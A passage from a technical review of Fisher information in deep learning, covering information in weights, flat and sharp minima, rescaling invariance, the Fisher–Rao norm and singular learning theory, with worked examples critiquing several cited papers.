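Wei and Stocker (2016) showed in *Mutual information, Fisher information, and Efficient coding* that the approximation can be higher or lower than the mutual information. Neuroscientists had generally taken it for a lower bound, which it is in the test above, but it can be an upper bound when the noise is small. For example, if the noise on μ follows a Laplace distribution instead of a Gaussian, the approximation ends up 0.27 nats too high as the noise shrinks. *Fisher and Shannon Information in Finite Neural Populations* (2012) reports that Fisher information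 works for populations of about 100 neurons but can be misleading below about 50.

*Measurement-limited learning of conformational heterogeneity in cryo-electron microscopy* (2026) applies the corrected formula to N independent measurements of unknown parameters with prior covariance Σ, which gives ½ log det(NF + Σ⁻¹) − ½ log det Σ⁻¹. If Σ is s²I, this equals ½ log det(I + s²NF), the log term in the cost of storing a network's weights at β = 1. That term therefore approximates the Shannon information a dataset would provide about a network's true weights if someone had drawn those weights from P and used the network to generate the labels. But labels for photographs don't come from such a network, and SGD does not return a draw from the resulting posterior. Achille and colleagues therefore apply the formula in the other direction, with the training set as the stimulus and the trained weights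 as the response.

### From the weights to the training set

Let D be the training set written as a list of m numbers, for instance all its pixel values. Training turns D into weights w*(D). Let J now be the d×m matrix of derivatives of w* with respect to D, which describes how the trained weights change when the data change. We add Gaussian noise with covariance (β/N)F⁻¹ to the trained weights. This is the best noise when P is very wide.

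If D changes by a small δ, the centre of the noise moves by Jδ. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same covariance Σ and centres a distance u apart is ½uᵀΣ⁻¹u. The divergence between the weight distributions before and after the change is therefore

½ δᵀ [ (N/β) JᵀFJ ] δ.

The matrix in brackets is the Fisher information of the noisy weights about the dataset, because it stands where F stood in the expansion for small changes of the weights. Putting it into the formula of Brunel and Nadal gives

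I(w;D) ≈ entropy(D) + ½ E_D[ log det( (N/β) JᵀFJ ) ] − (m/2) log(2πe).

Achille and colleagues leave out the factor N, and their printed result includes β only once, although the derivation gives one β for each component of D. Both slips change the result only by an additive constant when m, N and β are fixed.

A small F means that the loss is flat around the trained weights, so the noise is wide and hides the exact weights that training reached. A small J means that training is stable, so a different dataset would have led to nearly the same weights. Both lower the estimate, which depends on their product. For example, with one data value of variance 1, one weight, and N/β = 1, the corrected formula is ½ log(1 + J²F).

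| Minimum | F | J | J²F | Information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, stable | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Sharp, unstable | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 4.61 |
| Flat, unstable | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 2.31 |

The weight stores almost nothing about the data at the sharp minimum with stable training, but a good deal at the flat minimum with unstable training. The product J²F also doesn't depend on the units of the weight. Halving the unit doubles J and divides F by four, so the product stays the same.

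Achille and colleagues conclude that lowering either factor lowers I(w;D). That is true if the other factor stays fixed, but the two are linked. *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information* (Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten, 2021) gives J for linear models trained to the minimum of a convex loss. Up to the scaling of the loss, J is −H⁻¹M, where M describes how the gradient changes with the data. With one weight and H ≈ F, J²F equals M²/F, so halving the curvature while M stays the same doubles the Fisher information about the dataset. This happens because a small change in the data shifts a flat minimum a long way. If training stops before the weights have settled in the flat directions, J is smaller and the effect is weaker. Whether flatness reduces the information therefore depends on how training ends, not only on F.

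### What the approximation assumes

J exists only if the dataset can change by small amounts, which is possible for pixels but not for labels. Achille and colleagues suggest describing the samples through the parameters of a generative model, which produces artificial examples. The choice of description matters because the determinant of JᵀFJ is zero if the description uses more numbers than the network has weights. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images contain 153.6 million pixel values, so for the small Inception network at least 98.9% of the eigenvalues are zero and the formula gives minus infinity.

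The sample mean is a small example of the same failure. If the data are 100 numbers of unit variance and the only weight is their average, JᵀFJ has one non-zero eigenvalue out of 100. The corrected formula, which adds the precision of the data's own distribution, gives ½ log(1 + 1/β). At β = 1 this is 0.35 nats, the exact value for an average with noise of variance 0.01.

**The approximation is accurate only when the weights nearly identify the training set.** The formula treats the datasets compatible with a given set of weights as a narrow cluster around the real one, as in the top rows of the table for the test with μ. But when a network generalises well for information-theoretic reasons, its weights reveal little about the data, and the approximation is at its worst. A Fisher information of at least 10 about each independent number in the dataset keeps the error within about 4%, and each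 number then contributes at least 1.2 nats. With 50,000 examples, guaranteeing a generalisation gap of at most ten percentage points allows 1,000 nats in total, so the whole training set would have to be described by at most about 830 numbers.

The formula estimates the information in the weights after the analyst adds Gaussian noise with covariance proportional to F⁻¹, in an amount that depends on β. SGD does not produce noise with this distribution. Achille and colleagues also assume that F barely changes when the dataset does, because otherwise the width of the noise would itself carry information about the data.

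The last objection doesn't apply if someone really adds the noise. Hannun and colleagues add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every weight of a linear model before releasing it, and use the same dataset matrix, which is then JᵀJ/σ². They interpret it with the Cramér–Rao bound rather than converting it to nats. Under this bound, the variance of any unbiased estimate is at least the inverse of the Fisher information. For the average of 100 numbers with noise variance 0.01, the Fisher information about any one number is 0.01. Even an adversary who knows the other 99 numbers can't make an unbiased estimate of the last one with a standard deviation below 10, though the numbers themselves vary by only about 1.

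Changing one training example at a time also avoids derivatives with respect to the data. Achille and colleagues did this with a small convolutional network pretrained on the handwritten digits 2 to 9. They trained it further to tell 0 from 1, then swapped one randomly chosen training example for another and repeated this further training with the same random seed. The two runs ended close together compared with the width of the noise that F allows. They tested only one swap on a very easy task, and compared the runs in a two-dimensional projection using only the diagonal of F.

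Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating informativeness of samples with Smooth Unique Information*, turned the comparison into a number. If training gives w with example i and w₋ᵢ without it, and one adds the same Gaussian noise with covariance Σ to both, the divergence between the two results is

½ (w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w₋ᵢ).

This is an upper bound on the Shannon information that the example contributes to the noisy weights, given the rest of the dataset. The bound doesn't require the dataset to be smooth or the weights to identify the dataset. F is a natural choice for Σ⁻¹ because it discounts changes in weights that the network doesn't use. For the average of 100 numbers, with noise variance 0.01, each example contributes about 0.005 nats. Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid retraining the network for every example by approximating it as linear in its weights, which they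 found accurate for pretrained networks.

### The experiment with one weight

Achille and colleagues tested the connection between the two measures on a problem small enough to estimate I(w;D). Each training set had 100 points from a Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The model had a single weight θ and predicted the mean as φ(θ). To imitate a deep network, they chose a function φ that takes the same value at several values of θ, so the loss had many equivalent minima. The minima near the origin were sharper because φ is steeper there.

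They trained the model with SGD on many datasets and varied the batch size. With smaller batches, θ ended up further from the sharp region. The Fisher information at the end of training and the Shannon information both fell, and they depended on batch size in a similar way. The Shannon information was about 4 nats, while the information in the weights with the best Gaussian P was between 4,000 and 5,000 nats.

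Xu and Raginsky's theorem illustrates the size of this difference. For losses between 0 and 1, it bounds the expected gap by √(I/(2N)). The squared error in the experiment has no upper limit, so this is only an illustration. With N = 100, the bound is 0.14 for 4 nats, 4.5 for 4,000 nats and 5.0 for 5,000. Since no gap can exceed 1, the bound from the Fisher-based value guarantees nothing. With 4,000 nats, it would take 100,000 examples to bring the bound down to 0.14.

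The larger figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's definitions. For one weight, the expected KL divergence from the best Gaussian P is the logarithm of the ratio between P's width and the typical width of Q. A value of 4,000 nats would require a ratio of about 10¹⁷³⁷. The expected divergence is the sum of I(w;D) and KL(Q(w), P), so its excess over Shannon's value is the second term, which should be modest for a single weight. For instance, the excess is only 1.6 nats if trained weights cluster in two bumps of width 0.1 around −1 and 1. The reported figure may come from a P that was much too narrow, or from a different normalisation. In networks with millions of weights, the expected divergence from a Gaussian P can exceed Shannon information by orders of magnitude, but this experiment is poor evidence for how large the excess is.

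The shared downward trend is also weaker evidence than it looks. Achille and colleagues computed the Shannon information after adding noise with variance 1/F, so a lower F automatically adds more noise to the weight. The formula with JᵀFJ also predicts no trend. Where φ has slope a, F is proportional to a², but θ moves only 1/a as much to follow a change in the data, so J is proportional to 1/a. The slope cancels, and the estimate is the same for sharp and flat minima. The measured fall must come from effects that the formula leaves out, such as noise so wide in the flat regions that it reaches neighbouring minima.

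It is also unclear whether all 4 nats are information about the data. By Brunel and Nadal's formula, the noisy estimate of a mean from 100 points carries about 1.6 nats about that mean. Achille and colleagues centre Q on the minimum that SGD reached, and the randomness of the run partly determines which of the equivalent minima SGD reaches. If they gave each run its own Q, their estimate counts this randomness as information about the data.

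### Do tasks with the same inputs share a Fisher matrix?

Achille and colleagues need one more step to argue that SGD lowers Shannon information as well as F. They reason that F is computed from the inputs but not the labels, "hence all tasks sharing the same domain share the same Fisher". SGD tends to prefer weights with low F, so it should concentrate the solutions to different tasks in the same regions. The weights should therefore reveal less about which dataset produced them.

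At fixed weights, the Fisher information F doesn't depend on the labels, but training on different labels leads to different weights. For example, a model with one weight w, log-odds wx, and inputs x that are always 1 or −1 has F = q(1−q), where q is the probability of "yes". If the labels follow the sign of x, training pushes w up, and at w = 5, F is 0.0066. If the labels are coin tosses, the best weight is close to 0, where F is 0.25, about 38 times as large for the same inputs.

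*Task2Vec* (Achille, Maji and colleagues, 2019), another paper that Achille and Soatto co-wrote, relies on this difference. It represents a classification task by the diagonal of F. The method starts from a network already trained to classify a large collection of photographs, retrains only its last layer on each new task, and computes F for the layers below. Some of the tasks used the same pictures of clothing and differed only in the labels, such as the type of garment or its material. Representations based on the average activations lumped these tasks together without sensible structure, while those based on F grouped related tasks, putting the labels for jeans, denim and ripped clothing near each other. The lower layers were identical for every task, so the differences in F came from the labels, through the retrained last layer. The size of F also correlated with the test error on the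 task.

Even for one trained network, F depends on which training images it is averaged over. *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (2020) splits the trace of F into contributions from correctly and randomly labelled examples, and predicts that the randomly labelled ones will dominate during training because networks learn them later. Bernstein and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. In one of the last convolutional layers, the leading eigenvectors of F separated correctly labelled from mislabelled examples better when they computed F on only the correctly labelled images.

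The argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. All tasks with the same inputs share the same map from weights to F, but each task's solutions are limited to the weights that fit its labels. If those regions of weight space are far apart, a preference for low F doesn't bring the solutions together.

### Effective information in the activations

Achille and colleagues use the same approximation again to estimate the effective information that a layer's activations z carry about the input x when the weights contain noise with covariance βF⁻¹.

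For small noise, the activations change linearly with the weights. If A is the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to the weights, the noise in z has covariance βAF⁻¹Aᵀ. If B is the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to the input, the Fisher information of the activations about the input is

(1/β) Bᵀ (AF⁻¹Aᵀ)⁻¹ B.

Putting this matrix into Brunel and Nadal's formula gives an estimate of the effective information. If all of F shrinks by some factor, the matrix shrinks by the same factor and the effective information falls.

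The paper, however, uses AFAᵀ in place of (AF⁻¹Aᵀ)⁻¹, and the two are not equal in general. Suppose that one activation depends equally on two weights, with Fisher information 100 and 0.01, and β = 1. The noise in the activation has variance 0.01 + 100, so the correct expression is about 0.01, whereas the paper's is 100.01, about ten thousand times larger. The two expressions also respond differently to changes in F. Halving the larger Fisher information roughly halves the trace of F and the paper's expression, but hardly changes the correct one, because the weight with the smaller Fisher information contributes nearly all the noise. A fall in the trace of F therefore doesn't imply a comparable fall in effective information.

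The reason for wanting low effective information is a result from Achille and Soatto about nuisances, meaning anything that affects the input but is irrelevant to the label, such as the lighting in a photograph. If z contains all the information about the label y that the input does, then for every nuisance n that affects z only through x,

I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y).

If a network's activations contain 10 nats about an image, including the 2.3 nats needed to identify which of ten equally likely classes it belongs to, they contain at most 7.7 nats about the lighting. A network that discards more of its input while keeping what it needs for the label therefore becomes less sensitive to nuisances such as lighting. Achille and colleagues conclude that networks with little information in their weights must learn invariant representations.

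This conclusion faces the same difficulty as the formula for the weights. The approximation requires that the activations nearly identify the input, but an invariant representation maps many inputs to the same activations. The last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 10 scores for an image of 3,072 pixel values, so the Fisher information about the input has at least 3,062 zero eigenvalues, and the formula gives minus infinity. The noise is also hypothetical. Achille and colleagues acknowledge that information about nuisances may remain in a network that doesn't use it, and that one can often reconstruct the input image from a classifier's last layer. Effective information thus measures what the network's later layers can use, and someone with access to the activations may recover much more.

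When a network's inputs are noisy, one can track Fisher information through it without adding noise to the weights. *Fisher information flow in artificial neural networks* (2025) does this for networks that estimate a physical quantity, such as the horizontal position of an object in camera images. After training, about 80% of the Fisher information about the position in the experimental images reached the output, compared with almost all of it for artificial Gaussian data. Because the noise comes from the measurement, there is no β to choose, but the method measures only information about the quantity the network estimates, not what else its layers retain.

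## Flat minima, rescaled weights and directions with zero Fisher information

When a network fits its data well, Fisher information is close to the curvature of the loss, so the claim that networks with low Fisher information generalise well is largely a claim about flat minima. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made that claim in *Flat Minima* (1997), before the work on Fisher information in deep networks. They described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error hardly changes, and designed a training algorithm to find one. They argued that a network in a flat region has a short description, so it should overfit less. The same argument is behind the Gaussian description length of the weights.

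The idea regained attention with *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), in which Keskar and colleagues found that large training batches lowered test accuracy by up to 5% compared with small ones, even in smaller networks, and led to markedly sharper minima. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) recounts that the accuracy gap remained even when training ran until the loss stopped improving. Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp basins, and that large-batch gradients contain too little noise to do this.

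The evidence from batch size is weaker than it first seemed. A network trained on 50,000 images gets a thousand updates per epoch with batches of 50, but only ten with batches of 5,000. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later experiments attributed the gap between small-batch and large-batch training to the smaller number of updates, and closed it by adjusting that number. The survey also describes training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy.

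### The rescaling objection

A more basic difficulty is that "flat" may not have a definite meaning. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with ReLU networks. If one multiplies all the weights entering a hidden unit by 10 and divides all the weights leaving it by 10, the network computes exactly the same function, because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z), but the curvature of the loss changes. A large enough factor can make the minimum as sharp as one likes.

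The smallest example is a network with two weights, a and b, and output f(x) = a·b·x. Suppose the model's labels are its output plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the inputs have a mean square of 1. The score is (y − abx) times (bx, ax), and averaging its outer product gives

F = [ b², ab ; ab, a² ],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. If the real labels follow f(x) = x, every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum, and with plenty of data H equals F there.

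| a | b | Output | Trace of F | Determinant of F | wᵀFw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | x | 100.01 | 0 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | x | 1,000,000 | 0 | 4 |

Raising b by 0.1 increases the loss by 0.005 at (1, 1) and by 0.5 at (10, 0.1). The second minimum is sharper in these coordinates, but the two networks give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well.

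The objection refutes the claim that sharp minima generalise badly, but a weaker claim is still possible because rescaling can't flatten a minimum without limit. The trace a² + b² is never less than 2|ab|, so the flattest version of this network is (1, 1), with a trace of 2. Networks that have a flat version might still generalise well. SGD might also rarely produce badly unbalanced weights, in which case trace and generalisation could correlate in practice.

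Dinh and colleagues also pointed out that, for any architecture, describing the same network in new coordinates can change the curvature drastically, much as describing a coin by its log-odds instead of its probability of heads changes its Fisher information. The survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) traces the problem to a mismatch between most definitions of flatness, which depend on the coordinates, and the theory behind flat minima, which relies on a KL divergence that does not depend on them.

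### The Fisher–Rao norm

The last column of the table, wᵀFw, is constant. Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a measure of complexity for this reason in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*. The Fisher–Rao norm is strictly the square root of wᵀFw, but the squared value is easier to work with.

To see why it doesn't change, multiply every weight of a ReLU network without bias terms by 1 + t. If the network has L hidden layers, it has L + 1 layers of weights, and each contributes one factor, so the output grows by (1 + t)^(L+1). Differentiating at t = 0 gives

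Σᵢ wᵢ ∂f/∂wᵢ = (L + 1) f.

Since wᵀFw is the average squared product of the weights with the score, it follows that

wᵀFw = (L + 1)² · E[ (f · ∂ℓ/∂f)² ],

where ℓ is the loss on one example. The right-hand side contains only the depth and the outputs. Any two sets of weights that give the same function in the same architecture therefore have the same norm. Here L + 1 = 2 and the average is 1, which gives 4.

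This result also means that the norm depends on the weights only through the network's outputs. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, the norm is (L + 1)² times the mean square of the output. Suppose two networks of the same depth fit their training labels exactly, and the second network's labels are a shuffled copy of the first's. Their outputs on the training inputs have the same mean square, so their norms are equal, although the second network has memorised random labels.

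The norm also depends on depth. When all weights are 1, the functions wx, abx and abcx all return x, but their norms are 1, 4 and 9.

The invariance also doesn't extend to arbitrary changes of coordinates. For a fair coin, multiplying F on both sides by the parameter gives 0.5² × 4 = 1 when the parameter is the probability, but 0 when it is the log-odds, because a fair coin's log-odds are 0. Liang and colleagues claim only an "infinitesimal" invariance for nonlinear changes of coordinates, meaning that the length of a tiny step doesn't change.

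### Dividing the curvature by a metric

Another repair is to measure curvature relative to a matrix that changes in the same way as H when the coordinates change. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) argue in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* that the coordinate problem Dinh and colleagues found arises partly because people forget to transform the metric G, a positive-definite matrix that defines lengths in weight space. Computing a trace or determinant of H implicitly uses G, but G is usually the identity, so people leave it out of the formula.

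If a change of coordinates has Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old, then H at a minimum becomes J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹ and G becomes J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹. The product G⁻¹H becomes J(G⁻¹H)J⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as G⁻¹H, and therefore the same trace and determinant. This invariance holds for every metric G, including one that is the identity in the original coordinates.

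The reply does not answer the rescaling objection, however. If we take the network (1, 1) with G = I and rename the weights a′ = 10a and b′ = b/10, its coordinates become (10, 0.1) and the trace of its curvature matrix becomes 100.01. The metric becomes the diagonal matrix with entries 0.01 and 100, so the trace of G⁻¹H is still 2. But if SGD had ended at (10, 0.1) in the original coordinates, G would still be the identity and the trace of G⁻¹H would be 100.01. Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish these two cases, leave symmetries such as rescaling to future work, and say that they are not proposing a better predictor of generalisation.

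F handles both cases because rescaling the weights changes F in the same way as H. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) therefore use tr(F⁻¹H) in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, where they call it Riemannian sharpness and prove that it is invariant. But if H equals F, then F⁻¹H is the identity matrix, and its trace is d, the number of weights, however sharp or flat the network is. The better the model fits, the closer the measure comes to this count.

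F must also have an inverse. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that F has no inverse in overparametrised networks, so it isn't a valid metric there. In the a·b·x example, the determinant of F is zero everywhere. Ahmed and colleagues assume an invertible F in their theory. In their experiments, they keep only the diagonals of H and F, add a small damping constant to each entry of F, and sum the ratios.

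Because the diagonals of H and F agree in ReLU networks without normalisation layers, every ratio would be 1 without damping, and the measure would equal the number of weights that affect the outputs. Ahmed and colleagues' ReLU network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) has over 200,000 weights, yet they report values from about 170 to 73,000 at the end of training. Their measure is about 500 times the ordinary trace of H, whether the trace is 0.8 or 144. Dividing every curvature by the same constant, about 0.002, would produce this, so the damping constant, rather than F, probably dominated the denominators. In that case, the measure is the ordinary trace multiplied by a constant.

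Damping also breaks the invariance. In the two-weight example with a damping constant of 0.01, the balanced network has a diagonal of F equal to (1, 1), so the sum of ratios is 1.98. For weights (10, 0.1), the diagonal is (0.01, 100) and the sum is 1.50. Without damping, the sum would be 2 in both cases. Ahmed and colleagues found that their measure changed under rescaling, though much less than the plain trace. They attribute this change to the diagonal estimate of F, but the diagonal transforms correctly under rescaling.

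They also derive a PAC-Bayes bound meant to show that low values of their sharpness measure guarantee a small generalisation gap. As printed, the bound has this measure in the denominator, so it gets tighter as the minimum gets sharper, the opposite of what they conclude. The smallest eigenvalue of F is also in the denominator, so the bound is infinite whenever F has a zero eigenvalue.

### Moving the reference distribution with the weights

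A third possible repair uses the fact that KL(Q, P) stays the same when the same invertible transformation is applied to both Q and P. For the network with weights (a, b) = (1, 1), N = 1000, β = 1 and a reference distribution P of width 1 in both directions, storing the weights takes 4.30 nats with Gaussian Q and P. For (10, 0.1) with the same P it takes 55.26 nats, of which 50 come from the squared size of a. If P is instead ten times wider for a and ten times narrower for b, the total is again 4.30 nats.

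Choosing widths of 10 and 0.1 after seeing the weights (10, 0.1) uses the data to choose P, so the PAC-Bayes theorem no longer applies. The sender can instead rescale the network to (1, 1) before transmitting it, because the receiver needs only the function. The function's description length is then the shortest among its equivalent versions, which is 4.30 nats. A generalisation guarantee for a flat network can therefore also apply to a sharp network that computes the same function.

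Choosing P is closely related to choosing the metric. When P has covariance A instead of s²I, the log term is ½ log det(I + (N/β)AH), so A has the same role as G⁻¹. If A is proportional to F⁻¹ and H ≈ F, every direction contributes equally and the term is proportional to d, so it only counts parameters, as tr(F⁻¹H) does. Invariance is easy to obtain, but whether the resulting number tracks generalisation depends on the choice of A, which the geometry doesn't determine.

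### Confident outputs look flat

The invariant measures don't change when the weights change but the network's probabilities stay the same. They do change when the probabilities change, even if every decision stays the same. Suppose a·b·x is now the log-odds of a yes/no classifier, where x is 1 or −1 and the sign of x determines the right answer. If a and b are positive, increasing both makes the classifier more confident without changing any of its answers.

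| a = b | Probability of the right answer | Trace of F | wᵀFw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.393 | 0.786 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.141 | 1.130 |
| 3 | 0.99988 | 0.0022 | 0.040 |

All three classifiers are 100% accurate. Increasing the weights from 2 to 3 lowers the trace about 64-fold and the Fisher–Rao quantity about 28-fold. Both fall because the factor q(1−q) shrinks exponentially as the log-odds rise, while the other factors grow only as powers of the weights.

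Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, ran the most direct test of whether flatter networks are better when the measure is immune to rescaling, and the effect of confidence matters for interpreting their results. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with and without three common forms of regularisation: weight decay, augmentation (random rotations and crops of the training images) and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the loss at the worst point near the current weights. For each of ten random seeds, every method used the same initial weights and data order. They measured sharpness with the Fisher–Rao norm and with relative flatness, which multiplies the curvature in the last layer by products of that layer's weights so that rescaling cancels. On both measures,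 higher values mean a sharper minimum.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results were as follows.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap (points of accuracy) | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 28.1 | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 27.9 | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 | 0.107 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
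| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The unregularised network was the flattest and the least accurate. The sharpest network was the most accurate, and it was also better calibrated and performed better on corrupted images. SAM, which is designed to find flat minima, increased sharpness on both measures.

Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, and that some tasks need a complex function. They support this with a small experiment on 100 points in two concentric circles, one per class. Randomising some of the labels led to sharper minima and worse test accuracy, as earlier work had found. Moving the circles closer together also led to sharper minima, but these networks all classified every training and test point correctly. Sharpness can thus come from a tight boundary between classes as well as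 from memorisation.

The unregularised network's confidence on its training images is a simpler explanation for at least part of the CIFAR-10 result. It classified 100% of those images correctly (test accuracy plus the gap), against 97.7% for the network trained with augmentation and SAM. A network that fits every training image with near certainty has tiny gradients and so a tiny Fisher–Rao norm. The study compared networks after the same amount of training, not at the same training loss. The circles results may have the same problem, since points near the boundary are harder to classify with confidence. Mason-Williams and colleagues also computed the norm from gradients of the training loss, which use the true labels, and their architectures don't satisfy the assumptions of Liang and colleagues' theorem.

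The pattern also varies. On TinyImageNet, SAM alone made the network slightly flatter by the Fisher–Rao norm (0.43 instead of 0.48) and raised its accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%. Augmentation alone raised the norm to 25.9 and hardly changed the accuracy, which was 50.8%. Flatter minima went with smaller generalisation gaps among the unregularised networks, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. A correlation within one training recipe can evidently reverse when one pools several recipes.

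### Directions with zero Fisher information

In the a·b·x example, as in the two-weight ReLU network, the determinant of F is zero because raising a and lowering b by the same small fraction leaves the output unchanged to first order. Every hidden unit of a ReLU network adds at least one direction with zero Fisher information, because one can rescale each unit separately. Units that don't affect the output add more. For example, if all the weights leaving a unit are zero, changing the weights entering it doesn't change the output.

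The log-determinant of F is then minus infinity. The classical count of ½ log N nats per weight also fails, because it assumes that the good weights form a small ellipsoid, and in the example they form a long curve.

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the ellipsoid with a direct measurement of volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss on new data is within ε of the best possible. If F has no zero eigenvalues, the region is an ellipsoid with radius proportional to √ε, and V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2). In general, for smooth enough models,

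V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

as ε goes to zero. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. The smaller λ is, the more slowly the volume shrinks as one demands a better fit, and the less precisely one has to specify the weights. It is never larger than d/2.

For the model a·b·x with true function f(x) = x, the excess loss is ½(ab − 1)². The good weights form a strip around the curve ab = 1 whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. If the true function is zero, the excess loss is ½a²b², and the good weights lie near the axes a = 0 and b = 0. On the square where a and b both lie between −1 and 1, the area with excess loss below ε is 4t(1 + log(1/t)), where t = √(2ε). So λ is again ½, with multiplicity 2, whereas d/2 is 1. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) works through nearly the same example. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients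 of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a general upper bound on λ that equals ½ in this case.

The next table compares this model with one that has two independent weights, f = a·x₁ + b·x₂, when the true function is zero and the inputs are uncorrelated with a mean square of 1.

| ε | Share of the square with two independent weights | Nats | Share of the square with a·b·x | Nats |
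|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.6% | 4.2 | 42% | 0.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0.016% | 8.8 | 7.4% | 2.6 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00016% | 13.4 | 1.1% | 4.5 |

The columns in nats give minus the natural logarithm of the share, which is roughly the information needed to pick out a good set of weights. With two independent weights, each hundredfold cut in ε adds 4.6 nats. With a·b·x, the first cut adds 1.7 nats and the second adds 1.9, and the increase per cut approaches 2.3 as ε shrinks further.

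Fisher information gives the right exponent at most points of the zero set, but not all. At (1, 0), F has one non-zero eigenvalue, so half its rank is ½, which equals λ. At (0, 0), F is the zero matrix, so half its rank is 0, but λ is still ½. The Gaussian cost is also wrong at (0, 0). Because the curvature there is zero, the noise is set as wide as P and the predicted increase in loss is zero. With s = 1, noise of that width raises the average loss by 0.5 nats per example, or 500 nats for a thousand examples.

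Watanabe's theorem shows that, for a Bayesian who averages over all weights, the complexity penalty is λ log N − (m−1) log log N plus a bounded term, instead of the classical (d/2) log N. For the a·b·x model with N = 1000 and a true function of zero, the first two terms come to 1.5 nats, against 6.9 for the classical formula. The expected excess loss on new data is λ/N, or 0.0005 instead of 0.001. The theorem assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, and Levine stresses that it applies to Bayesian learning and not directly to SGD.

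The learning coefficient λ does not change under rescaling or any other smooth, invertible change of weights, since such a change affects the constant c but not the exponent. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, present this as an advantage over measures of flatness based on H. However, λ does not depend on the size of any nonzero curvature. In the earlier worked example, the soft weight took almost no information to store with a thousand examples, yet it adds ½ to λ, as much as the stiff one. The learning coefficient describes what happens as N grows without limit, but in practice N is fixed.

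### Estimating the learning coefficient

Exact values of λ exist only for certain simple models. For trained networks, people estimate the local learning coefficient, which Lau and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which applies the same definition to a small neighbourhood of the trained weights w*. The idea is to let the weights wander randomly around w* and see how much the loss rises. One draws samples with probability density proportional to

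exp( −κ·L_D(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² ),

where γ sets how strongly the samples stay near w*, and κ sets how strongly they avoid high loss. Watanabe's theory suggests κ = N/log N. The estimate is κ times the difference between the average loss of the samples and the loss at w*. In practice one draws the samples by running Langevin dynamics with a pull back towards w*.

When the loss is a quadratic bowl with curvatures hᵢ, the estimate works out to

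½ Σᵢ κhᵢ/(κhᵢ + γ).

A direction adds about ½ to the estimate if its curvature is well above γ/κ and almost nothing if it is well below. The trace term in the Gaussian cost has the same form. With curvatures of 10 and 0.001 and κ = 1000, the estimate is 0.75 for γ = 1 and 0.50 for γ = 100, while the true λ is 1. The estimate depends on curvature, which is arguably what one wants at a fixed N, but it also depends on settings that the researcher chooses. Because γ penalises distance in the original coordinates, the estimate is also not exactly invariant under rescaling.

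Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested such estimates on large models. They also proved that a sender can transmit N examples with an excess length of λ log N − (m−1) log log N nats, plus a bounded term, over the best possible code. This extends the classical description-length result to models whose F has zero eigenvalues. If λ measures how precisely one has to specify the weights, networks with a larger λ should be harder to compress.

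They used Pythia, a family of open language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and checkpoints saved throughout training. For each checkpoint, they rounded every weight to a grid of evenly spaced values and found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. The number of intervals in this grid rose linearly with the estimated local learning coefficient over a large range of training steps, with an R² of 0.98 for all the models shown in the main results. Models with larger estimates also tended to be harder to compress by other methods, such as factorising the weight matrices.

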